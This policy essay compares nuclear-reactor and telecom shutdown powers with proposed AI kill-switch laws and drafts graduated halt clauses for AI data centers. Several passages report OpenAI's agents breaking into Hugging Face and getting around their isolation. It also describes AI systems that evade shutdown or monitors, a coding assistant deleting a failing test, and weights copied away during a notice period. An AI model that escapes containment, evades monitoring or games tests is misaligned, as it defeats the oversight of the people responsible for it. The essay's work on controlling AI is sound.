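The NRC has sometimes asked operators to shut down reactors before ordering them to. In 1983 it gave the operators of five reactors 30 days to shut down and inspect their cooling pipes, after at least 11 other reactors had developed potentially dangerous cracks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. An anonymous source quoted in NZPA's *N-reactors must close* said the operators had refused repeated requests to shut down voluntarily. The NRC also asked first at Davis-Besse in 2001, but the company made a counteroffer.

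The trouble began at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, where cracks turned up in the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid can leak through such cracks, and a badly cracked nozzle could fly out and leave a hole. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

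GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, reports that the NRC had good reason to suspect a leak at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a manager at FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's license did not allow any leakage of this kind, so a confirmed leak would have justified a shutdown order. But NRC staff believed they needed direct proof, which they could get only by shutting the plant down to inspect it, a problem GAO called a Catch-22.

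The staff then drafted an order on the other available ground, a potentially hazardous condition. The agency had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so they used the five safety principles in its guidance on requests to change a license. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them, and later that it probably failed the fifth.

The draft order went to the commissioners on November 21. At the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the operator would make a significant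 difference, but later learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the job to someone who had other duties.

FirstEnergy shut the plant down in February as agreed. On March 7, 2002, it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid, where leaking acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's water, and the lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant did not reopen for two years.

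The NRC had calculated the risk of waiting. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at about 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC would generally refuse a license change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk of core damage, under the guidance the staff had borrowed, so the estimate was over five times the limit. Officials thought this acceptable because the extra operation would last only seven weeks. GAO's consultants found that the calculation also ignored corrosion, so the true risk was higher.

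### Was the NRC unwilling to use its power?

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy, and that the agency had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The agency's lawyers had approved the draft order, but its director of reactor regulation told the inspector general that he lacked a regulatory basis for the order and so had never intended to issue it.

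The commissioners rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), the NRC chairman, replied in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the August request had allowed companies to argue for a later date from the start. The agency's experts had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern before February 16, and the inspection proved them right about the size and type of the cracks. No senior official remembered the director raising doubts, and Meserve was certain that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify the delay. He also thought it unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody knew about at the time.

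Meserve has a point about hindsight, since the staff were deciding about cracks and judged them correctly. But the corrosion was foreseeable. GAO notes that the NRC had recognized in an internal 1994 memo that leaks through cracks could corrode the lid, but had set the problem aside because serious damage would take at least six to nine years. A regulator can be right about the danger it is studying and still miss a worse one. In this case, a shutdown in December would have revealed both the cracks and the corrosion.

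It is hard to tell how much money influenced the decision. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's claim, because the agency had not documented the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC sent FirstEnergy its reasons a year late. NRC officials complained that GAO's report lacked balance (NRC 2004), and the agency rejected GAO's recommendation that it write guidance for shutdown decisions.

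The NRC had acted firmly in 1979, 1983 and 1987, so regulators do sometimes use such powers, although a handful of well-known cases cannot show how often they hesitate. The NRC seems to have hesitated at Davis-Besse because its evidence was weaker. It could establish a programming error and sleeping operators while the plants were running, but at Davis-Besse it had only a strong inference. An early shutdown would certainly cost one company money within weeks, whereas waiting carried a small probability of disaster. Once FirstEnergy offered a compromise, an official who still insisted on the order would have had to justify closing the plant on December 31 rather than February 16.

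AI regulators are likely to face the same difficulty. Testers might suspect that a model in training has a hidden dangerous ability, and need to pause the run to find out. A suspension clause will be of little use if the regulator has to prove the danger before ordering the pause. The current NRC rule requires less than proof, but a lower standard helps only if officials know they may rely on it.

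### Telecommunications: politicians decide

Telecommunications law gives the decision to order a stop to ministers and presidents more often than to technical regulators. Under section 132 of Britain's *Communications Act 2003*, a minister can instruct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or service if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. Ofcom must comply, but it chooses the terms of its direction to the company and must specify which networks and services the direction covers.

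The suspension starts when Ofcom notifies the company, unless the direction sets a later time, and by default it has no end date. The company gets an opportunity to object to the effects and propose a remedy only after that, "as soon as practicable". Ofcom can require the company to compensate its customers for their losses and for "annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety". A company that keeps operating despite the suspension commits a criminal offense under the act's *powers to deal with emergencies*.

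Section 132 allows a fast suspension and makes a minister politically responsible for it. Its review is weaker because the act doesn't provide for anyone like the NRC's presiding officer, who would test the evidence within days. The suspension is also indefinite, so the company depends on the minister or Ofcom to reopen the question. For AI, the compensation rule could give a cloud company a strong reason to fight the order, since it might have to pay thousands of customers because of one tenant's training run.

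In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities in wartime and some other emergencies. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a legal commentary, calls these powers sweeping and perhaps troubling. They are broadest for radio. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, according to the text published by govinfo, the government's document service. The president can close wire communications facilities only during a war or threat of war, according to the version in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). That power expires within six months of the end of the war or threat, and Congress can end it sooner.

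Section 706 would probably not stop a training run. A president might use it to cut a data center's outside connections and shut out remote users, but the chips inside could keep computing. The time limit on the power over wire communications is still worth copying, because it ends the government's authority automatically unless the emergency continues.

India writes emergency powers into its telecommunications licenses. The Department of Telecommunications' *License Agreement for Unified License* (2024) is a contract between the President of India and the telecommunications company. According to a summary by CYRILLA, an online library of digital rights law, the company must follow directions that the government issues in the public interest during a national emergency, war, low-intensity conflict or "any other eventuality". The government can also revise the license's clauses whenever it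 considers this necessary for national security and the public interest. The department's license for private networks contains a similar list and lets the government suspend the license in all or part of the area that the company covers.

The Indian wording, "any other eventuality," invites overuse because the government itself declares that the eventuality exists, which leaves very little for a company or a court to examine. The NRC, by contrast, has to describe a hazard, and someone can then ask whether the evidence supports it. The unpublished American directive against Anthropic's models raises the same concern as the Indian wording. When a power requires neither stated grounds nor evidence, a government can use it as quickly against a company that has annoyed a minister as against a dangerous training run.

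### The "stop buzzer"

The telecommunications rule closest to what an AI laboratory might need covers radio experiments. U.S. universities, hospitals, research laboratories and equipment manufacturers can get a single license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a whole program of experiments, without applying for each one. The danger is that an experiment will interfere with someone else's signal, such as an ambulance radio.

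The rules, published by eCFR, require the licensee to name one person who is responsible for all the experiments and can stop any of them. The license lists that person's contact details, which must work at any hour. Each experiment also needs a "stop buzzer", a contact who is available throughout the experiment and can end all transmissions immediately. The FCC's *Stop Buzzer Template* has spaces for the names, email addresses and telephone numbers of a main contact and a substitute.

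The licensee posts a description of each experiment online at least ten days before it starts, and can then begin without specific approval. Other license holders can object in the meantime, but only the FCC can forbid the experiment. In exchange for letting experiments start this way, the FCC keeps the power to prohibit or change them at any time, without notice or a hearing.

That is a reasonable bargain for research, and it would be easy to apply to AI. A public list of large experiments, each with a telephone number, would have given Hugging Face numbers to start calling when OpenAI's agents broke in. But a license that can end without a hearing suits an experiment costing thousands of dollars better than a data center costing billions. A company would find it hard to borrow money for a site whose license could end that way.

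### Where the comparison holds, and where it fails

Like a nuclear plant, a frontier-scale cluster occupies a known site, draws a great deal of power and loses its owner money every day it is idle. These similarities matter for delivering a stop order. The 1979 orders are a particularly good precedent because a single flaw in shared software affected several plants run by different companies. AI companies also share tools and models, so a flaw in a shared tool or model could require halts at several sites on the same day.

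Nuclear licensing is simpler in one way because the licensee controls the whole site. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that an applicant must own the site or hold a lease that gives it full access and control. An applicant with a parent company must show that it will remain the site's "controlling mind". In a rented data center, the landlord, the cloud company and the developer might each fail that test.

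A more serious difference is that nobody can copy a reactor or move it overnight. Once the five reactors in 1979 were in cold shutdown, an earthquake could no longer wreck a running plant, and the companies could not have used their 48 hours' notice to recreate that danger elsewhere. A one-terabyte copy of a model's weights would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second, which is modest for a large data center, so 48 hours would be enough to send more than 200 copies. A notice period that allows an orderly reactor shutdown could therefore defeat a halt order for AI, unless the order also forbids transfers from the moment it arrives.

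The stop buzzer has a similar limitation. It works because interference ends when the transmitter stops transmitting, and because the people affected by the interference usually notice it. Stopping the chips would not undo a theft of weights or recall agents that had already reached other companies' computers. OpenAI's agents also looked for a way around their restrictions, which a radio transmitter does not do.

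Nuclear hazards are also better measured than the hazards of AI training. The NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse left out the corrosion that nearly caused an accident, but the agency had a limit to compare the estimate with. Auditors could later show that the estimate exceeded the limit and ask why the plant had kept running. An official deciding whether to halt a training run has no agreed way to calculate the chance that the model will escape control, and no accepted limit for that chance. The company could more easily argue that an order to halt was arbitrary, and it would be harder to hold an official to account for wrongly letting the run continue.

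## Drafting a halt clause for AI data centers

A halt clause has to specify who may give the order, on what grounds, how fast the company must obey, how long the halt can last and where the company can object. It also has to define what stops, which could be one job, one model, one customer's work or a whole building. In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain drafted provisions covering most of these points, the Americans in a bill aimed at AI companies and the British in an amendment aimed at data centers. Neither text is a license condition, but someone drafting one can borrow from both and avoid some of their mistakes.

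### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to two events that summer. The Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to take Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

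Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down an AI system.
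- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

The definition leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.

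Only the second kind of incident requires harm. Under a literal reading of the clause, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work has pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary's response has to be proportionate, so shutting down a company's main product over a deleted test would be unlawful. But an administration that wanted a pretext could find a similar incident in the bug reports from most weeks.

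In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, praised it in the sponsors' announcement for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text does not go that far. It mentions credible risk only among the factors the Secretary must consider when writing rules on the shutdown capabilities that companies maintain. If testers found that a new model could design a biological weapon, the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident, unless the model had hidden the ability. NRC staff were in a similar position at Davis-Besse, where they could get the proof they wanted only by shutting the plant down.

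### Whom and what the American bill leaves out

An order would go to a company that operates a large AI model, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A landlord has no duties under the bill, and neither does a company that only rents out chips. (A cloud company that sells access to somebody else's model might qualify in its own right.)

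Leaving out the data center matters most in a loss of control, because the order would then go to the company that has just lost control of its model. If that company's engineers could not stop the model, the bill would give the Secretary no power to order the data center's operator to cut the electricity. One advantage of binding the developer is that the order applies wherever the developer runs the model, whereas an order under a site license would stop the model only at that site and might leave it running elsewhere.

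The law is less clear about models that a company keeps to itself. A laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt, however capable its models were. A company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use might have to be able to stop both. Selling the first brings the company under the law, and it must then be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include the second. The company's lawyers would reply that Congress meant the model on sale, since selling it is what brings the company under the law. A drafter could prevent this argument by adding the words "whether or not released".

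The list of things a company must be able to stop includes inference, all user access, access for particular accounts or patterns of use, and the "technology" as a whole, but it does not mention training. Shutting down the technology could arguably include stopping a training run, and the Secretary can order actions that are not on the list. Even so, a company that had never built or tested a way to halt training could fairly say that it had not been required to.

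The bill also covers a model only once its development has used computing worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is 50 million chip-hours. A 100-megawatt site with 70,000 chips would take 30 days to reach that threshold, and all of Colossus 2 would take about two days. A halt order could not apply to the model before then, and a court might decide that a half-trained model has not been "developed" even after it passes the threshold.

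Later rules might close some of these gaps. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of the covered companies and models within 90 days of the act's passage and every year afterward, so a rule could perhaps bring in data centers. A company that objected would argue that adding data centers goes beyond the update Congress asked for.

### Speed, duration and review

The bill sets no deadline for the halt itself. The company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical data recorded while it runs), notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. Officials must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. A license should include the same duty to verify, since in June the public had to rely on Anthropic's own statement that its models were offline.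 The duty to preserve weights needs revision, because a company could satisfy it by copying the weights to another country, which the official who ordered the halt would not want.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer by then. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it.

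Under the Kill Switch Act, the official who issued the order also judges the first challenge to it, and can defeat the challenge by not acting on it. The NRC's procedure is fairer because a presiding officer tests the evidence within days, although the reactor stays shut in the meantime. The Act also sets no expiry date and no conditions for restarting. A company that fixed the problem in a week would still have to persuade the Secretary to lift the order, and the law doesn't define a sufficient fix.

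### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The sponsors clearly believed the bill covered the incident, since their announcement cites it, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it did not. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and it could have said that they were still pursuing the goal it had given them when they hacked something in the wrong place.

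The wording helps OpenAI more than the sponsors may have realized. The sponsors define red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. But they exclude red-teaming "or *other* structured testing", which must mean tests that lack at least one of those three features. The exclusion could therefore cover a test in an environment that turned out not to be controlled.

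On the opposite reading, the exclusion does not cover the break-in, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The exclusion exists so that companies can provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without having to report every instance to the government. Extending it to an attack on a third party's computers makes little sense. The agents also got around their isolation from one another, which looks like the bill's example of a system altering safety restrictions without authorization.

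The second reading is probably better, because the first would exempt the accident that a dangerous test is most likely to cause. But an official who must decide quickly whether to issue an order should not also have to decide which reading is correct. One more sentence in the clause would settle the question: "This exclusion ceases to apply when the system gains access to any computer, account or network outside the test environment."

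Even with that sentence, the bill would have done little in the first few days. Hugging Face would have had no duty to report the attack. OpenAI took four days to trace the agents to itself and would then have had 15 days to file its report, so the government might not have learned of the incident until day 19.

The Secretary would also have had to choose what to stop. Ending user access would have cut off OpenAI's paying customers without affecting OpenAI's own agents. Closing a data center would have stopped the agents running there, along with everyone else's work. The sensible order would have been to stop the test jobs, keep their records and leave the rest of the company running, which the bill would allow.

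A license condition on the data center might have worked faster if Hugging Face had been able to trace the attack to a building. An official could have called the site's operator and had it block outgoing connections from the suspect racks before anyone knew which tenant was using them. This would not have worked if the agents had routed their traffic through other companies' machines, as human hackers usually do.

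### Britain's "last-resort" powers

The British draft starts with the data center. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with a campaign group that opposes the development of superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The same group endorsed the American bill, so the two drafts are less independent than they look. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven other MPs who signed Sobel's draft: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

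The amendment would have allowed ministers to write regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system "used or deployed" by one. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has a security or operational compromise, that an AI system deployed by a data center caused or contributed to it, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

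This trigger is better than the American one because the Secretary of State does not have to wait for deaths or prove that they will happen, and a trivial malfunction would not qualify.

The amendment also requires much more preparation. Data center operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, keep a secure channel open for the government's instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another. If an operator neglected these duties, the Secretary of State or someone acting for the government could close the premises or turn the systems off directly. The American bill gives the government no such power.

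Sobel told MPs that the cost would be minimal because only a handful of data centers would need equipment and some already have it. That may be true of the equipment, but he gave no estimate for the exercises, and a realistic exercise would interrupt paying work.

The draft's weakness is its definitions. An AI system is "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which a model in training is not. Operators of training clusters would therefore have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse with it, but a dangerous training run would not give the Secretary of State grounds to order its use. Sobel evidently wanted the power to reach further. He said in a debate on June 2 that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centers, and would apply "where there is sufficient evidence that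 things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). But his draft mentions superintelligence only in the list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament.

The right to go to court has a similar flaw. Sobel assured the Commons that any operator who received a direction could immediately apply to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or award compensation. But, presumably by mistake, the text published by the UK Parliament attaches that right to the step-in powers, which the government uses against operators it suspects of an offense. A company that promptly obeyed a shutdown direction would therefore have to rely on ordinary judicial review, while one that had neglected its duties could use the new right.

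### What happened to it

Sobel never put the amendment to a vote. During the debate on June 16, he said he would not seek one and asked the minister to consider adding the amendment to the bill (Hansard, 2026). MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all.

The minister answered that the government would already have enough power. Under Part 4 of the bill, the Secretary of State can give directions to a regulated company if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The minister gave the example of an order to stop using an AI model and isolate it.

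That authority would be useful for removing a suspect model from an electric utility. It is less suited to the data center running the model, because it applies only when the danger comes from a compromise of the regulated company's own systems. A data center's systems can be secure while a customer uses them to train a dangerous model.

The proposal came back in the House of Lords in September. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and, where national security required it, data centers. Clement-Jones called these powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise national infrastructure.

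The government rejected the idea within days. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking models in one country would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The BBC judged the measure unlikely to become law because the government opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about AI than the Cabinet Office, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

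Both are right about access to foreign models. If a dangerous model runs in Virginia, a British official can block its website, but that will accomplish very little. But the peers had also asked for power over data centers, and the government's reply does not address a system running on British chips. No foreign government can order those chips shut down. The reply amounts to an argument that the power would seldom be useful in Britain, which hosts few of the largest clusters. That argument is much weaker in the United States, which hosts most of them.

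UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a government proposal for "vendor-related directions", which would let the Secretary of State tell an essential business to stop using a supplier's product or to disable it. The supplier's own computers would keep running, so this is not a halt order, but it is carefully drafted. The Secretary of State must consider the direction necessary and proportionate, and the government must consult both the customer and the supplier where practicable. The direction must identify the product, give reasons, state when it takes effect and allow a reasonable time for each step. In October the government added a clause on inspecting and testing AI companies, which *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticized as very broad.

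However, the Secretary of State can withhold the reasons and skip the consultation on grounds of national security, and can forbid everyone involved to reveal that the direction exists. National security would be the grounds in nearly every AI emergency.

### Acting before an incident

Neither kill-switch draft covers a model that has acquired a dangerous ability but has done nothing wrong yet. The campaigners' more ambitious bill, which Sobel was due to present on September 8, does cover such a model. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures.

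ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because testing for this ability directly would be dangerous, the draft also lists "precursor skills" that would show a system is getting close. These skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction.

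An improvement in one of these skills is "material" if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. This test is promising for a halt clause because it requires expert judgment about a measured ability rather than proof of a future disaster, and it can apply to a checkpoint halfway through training. OpenAI's agents would have given an evaluator plenty of evidence for that judgment.

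The draft goes much further than a halt clause needs to. It would criminalize deliberate work to improve one of the skills, including a company's work on an autonomous system to find security flaws in its own network. A license could use the same test to justify a pause of a few days while testers examine the model, and leave Parliament to decide on a ban.

The draft would also let the government designate large suppliers of AI computing power, which would have to keep a register of who receives it, how much they receive and for what purpose, as far as the supplier knows. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was using its computing power to commit an offense. This would give officials some chance of hearing about a dangerous run while it could still be stopped. But a cloud company sees little of what its customers compute, so it may not notice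 anything suspicious.

### Stopping as little as possible

A false alarm costs much more when the order closes a building than when it pauses one job. If the owner of Colossus 2 writes off its $35.8 billion cost over five years, each idle day wastes about $20 million and a three-day halt wastes about $59 million, before counting lost customers. Pausing one job on a tenth of the chips for a day wastes about $2 million.

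If a halt would certainly prevent the harm, it pays for itself when

probability of the harm > cost of the halt ÷ size of the harm

The American bill treats $100 million in damage as serious. To prevent that much damage, the three-day halt of the whole site is worth ordering only if the harm is at least 59 percent likely, while the one-day pause is worth ordering at 2 percent. For a $10 billion disaster, the full halt is justified at 0.6 percent. No official will know these probabilities precisely, and dollars are a poor measure of deaths. Still, these figures show why a single standard of evidence would be a mistake. A standard strict enough for halting a whole site would prevent officials from pausing a suspicious job for a day to inspect it.

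The American bill would have the Secretary consider graduated measures, including slowing a model down, reducing its share of the chips, disabling one capability or reverting to an earlier version. These measures work well for a finished product, but a data center license needs different ones because the operator controls the machines, not the model's behavior. The clause below is an illustration, and a regulator would have to adjust the time periods.

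| Order | What it stops | Finding required | Who signs | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Copying weights off the site, deleting records | A credible report of an incident | Regulator's duty officer | 24 hours |
| Job pause | One training run or one group of agents | Reasonable suspicion that testing could confirm or dispel | Head of the regulator | 7 days |
| Customer suspension | Everything one customer runs on the site | The customer hid an incident or ignored an earlier order | Head of the regulator and a judge | 7 days |
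| Model withdrawal | All use of one model on the site | Reasonable grounds to expect serious harm | Head of the regulator and a judge | 14 days |
| Site halt | All AI computing in the building | The same, and a reason why a narrower order would fail | Head of the regulator and a judge | 3 days |

The official should be free to start with any of these. If agents were attacking a hospital and nobody could tell which job was responsible, starting with a hold would be absurd. In most other cases the hold should come first, because it can take effect as soon as the operator answers the phone and it costs almost nothing. It also stops a company from using the notice period to move its model elsewhere.

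A site halt does the most damage to people who have done nothing wrong, so it expires sooner than any other order except the hold, which stops no computing. Three days should be long enough to identify the dangerous job, and a narrower order can then replace the halt.

### Political abuse

A government could use a halt power to punish a company whose owner or chatbot had criticized the government. It could also threaten a halt, which would leave no record. The American bill offers little protection against either. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two other officials but can ignore their advice, and the president appoints all three and can dismiss them. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline.

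A second signature helps only if the second person can safely refuse. In the United States a federal judge is the obvious choice, since presidents cannot dismiss judges, and judges already approve urgent search warrants at night. The judge would decide whether the official had made the required finding, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the order was no wider than necessary. The judge would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous, which few judges are qualified to do. By contrast, one of the British ministers' September amendments would let a second minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, also exercise the bill's national security powers. Either minister could act alone, which would make the powers easier to use.

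The obvious objection to requiring a judge's signature is delay, because an AI agent that can break into a company in minutes could do so before the judge signs. The clause can allow for this by letting the regulator's signature take effect at once and lapse after 24 hours unless a judge also signs. An official acting in bad faith could still shut down a site for a day, but would have to explain the decision to a judge the next morning.

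An expiry date makes the government keep justifying a halt, whereas the American bill makes the company keep fighting to end it. To renew an order, the regulator should have to produce evidence it did not have the first time, or show that the company has not done what the order required. An order should also end if the official fails to answer a petition within five days.

A company might simply wait for the order to run out, but this is less of a concern if the regulator can renew it. In June, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on a fix, test it and lift the controls, so a 14-day order would have needed one renewal. That would not have been hard to justify if the testing was going well. A regulator that wants to renew for the fifth time probably needs a different power, such as revoking the license.

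Publishing a halt order takes little effort and would deter some abuse. Sobel's amendment would have required a report to Parliament within seven days, with reasons, and a debate in each House as soon as practicable. The directive against Anthropic's models, by contrast, was still unpublished months later, though everyone knew about that halt because the models' users noticed it. A duty to publish is more important for training runs, which a government could halt without anyone outside the company finding out. Within a day or two, a notice could name the company, the type of order, the legal ground and the expiry date, leaving details of the danger in a technical annex that stays sealed until it is safe to release. A court should have to approve any longer secrecy.

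These safeguards would not protect a company from a government willing to break the law, or from private pressure. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to, and a clause about orders does not cover requests. A license could require the regulator to log informal requests to stop and publish them later, which might at least make officials more careful about what they ask for.

### People who depend on the model

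Halting a widely used model can hurt people outside the dispute. In June, the partners using Claude Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity lost it for two weeks, along with everyone else. If the emergency had been a wave of AI-driven attacks, the government would have taken a tool away from some of the people defending against them. Sobel's amendment would make such harm almost certain, because it applies only to systems that many people or essential services use.

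PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, pointed out in its evidence to Parliament in January that the British bill did not require essential services to have a fallback if they had to switch off an AI system. The group argued that this would give operators an incentive to keep running a system they knew was compromised, since the alternative was a blackout. The lack of a fallback would also put pressure on the official, because few people would sign an order that might stop a hospital from admitting patients, however strong the evidence about the model.

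The American bill partly addresses this. When writing the rules on shutdown capabilities, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and may require a company to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the bill itself does not require this ability, and its emergency section requires only that users receive notice of the order as far as practicable.

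A license could require the cloud company to arrange a fallback before selling to essential services. The company would keep a list of these customers and agree with each one on a substitute, which might be an older model, a rival's model or staff working by telephone. An older model is the easiest substitute to arrange but the least reliable, because it may share the flaw that caused the halt. The company could also run essential services on separate racks, so that an order halting the site could exempt those racks by name.

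A developer that wanted to continue a training run during a halt would have an incentive to label it as hospital work and move it to the exempt racks. The exemption should therefore cover only finished models that the regulator has approved in advance, running on racks with too few chips to train a large model.

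## Limits that require a stop without an order

A halt order requires an official to learn of a problem, judge it serious enough to act on, and resist pressure to wait. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had drafted an order but still accepted a later shutdown date. A preset limit removes that decision from the official. The license sets a measurable condition, and if the site no longer meets it, the operator must fix the fault or stop by a deadline. Reactor licenses have contained such limits for decades.

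### What has to be working in a reactor

Every US reactor license has an appendix called the technical specifications (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). It sets safety limits for a few critical measurements, such as cooling water pressure. In the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, a template for reactors that Westinghouse designed, the example pressure limit is 2,735 pounds per square inch. If a running reactor exceeds it, the crew has one hour to bring the pressure down and stop the chain reaction. The plant then needs the NRC's permission to restart.

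The appendix also contains "limiting conditions for operation", or LCOs, which list the equipment that must be working. If a plant fails to meet one, the regulations in eCFR require the operator to shut down the plant or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. These conditions mainly ensure that backup equipment is available. Denton's office at the NRC explained that a plant's safety systems should still work if any single component fails, so the license requires all the duplicates to work and limits how long one can be out of service.

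In the template's example, a pump breaks and the operator has seven days to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the crew must stop the chain reaction within the next 6 hours and have the reactor cold within 36.

A plant also fails to meet the condition if its equipment fails a required test or the operator skips the test. However, an operator who discovers a skipped test and expects the equipment to pass gets at least 24 hours to perform it.

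### LCO 3.0.3

The pump example has no instructions for what to do if a second pump breaks before the crew has repaired the first. A general rule, LCO 3.0.3, covers such gaps. It applies when the specifications list no remedy for a fault, when the operator has not carried out the listed remedy in time, or when the remedy is to follow LCO 3.0.3 itself. The deadlines all run from the moment the rule takes effect:

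| Deadline | What the crew must have done | Typical coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Begun the shutdown | Normal operation |
| 7 hours | Reached "hot standby", with the chain reaction stopped | 350°F or more |
| 13 hours | Reached "hot shutdown" | Between 200°F and 350°F |
| 37 hours | Reached "cold shutdown" | 200°F or less |

The crew can abandon the shutdown if it repairs one of the two pumps in time. But the seven days still count from the first failure, with an extension of at most 24 hours if the second pump is the one still broken. Without this limit, a plant could run indefinitely with one pump or the other broken. The NRC template acknowledges a similar loophole for faults in different systems, where an operator could alternate between repairs and never have everything working at once.

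The rule is weaker at the start, because the clock normally begins when a senior operator on the shift determines that the plant has failed to meet a condition. That person must recognize the fault and admit it. An AI company that wanted more time could argue for days about whether an alarm was genuine. An AI license should start the clock when the equipment records the alarm and let the company dispute the alarm while the clock runs.

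### Why the NRC relaxed the one-hour deadline

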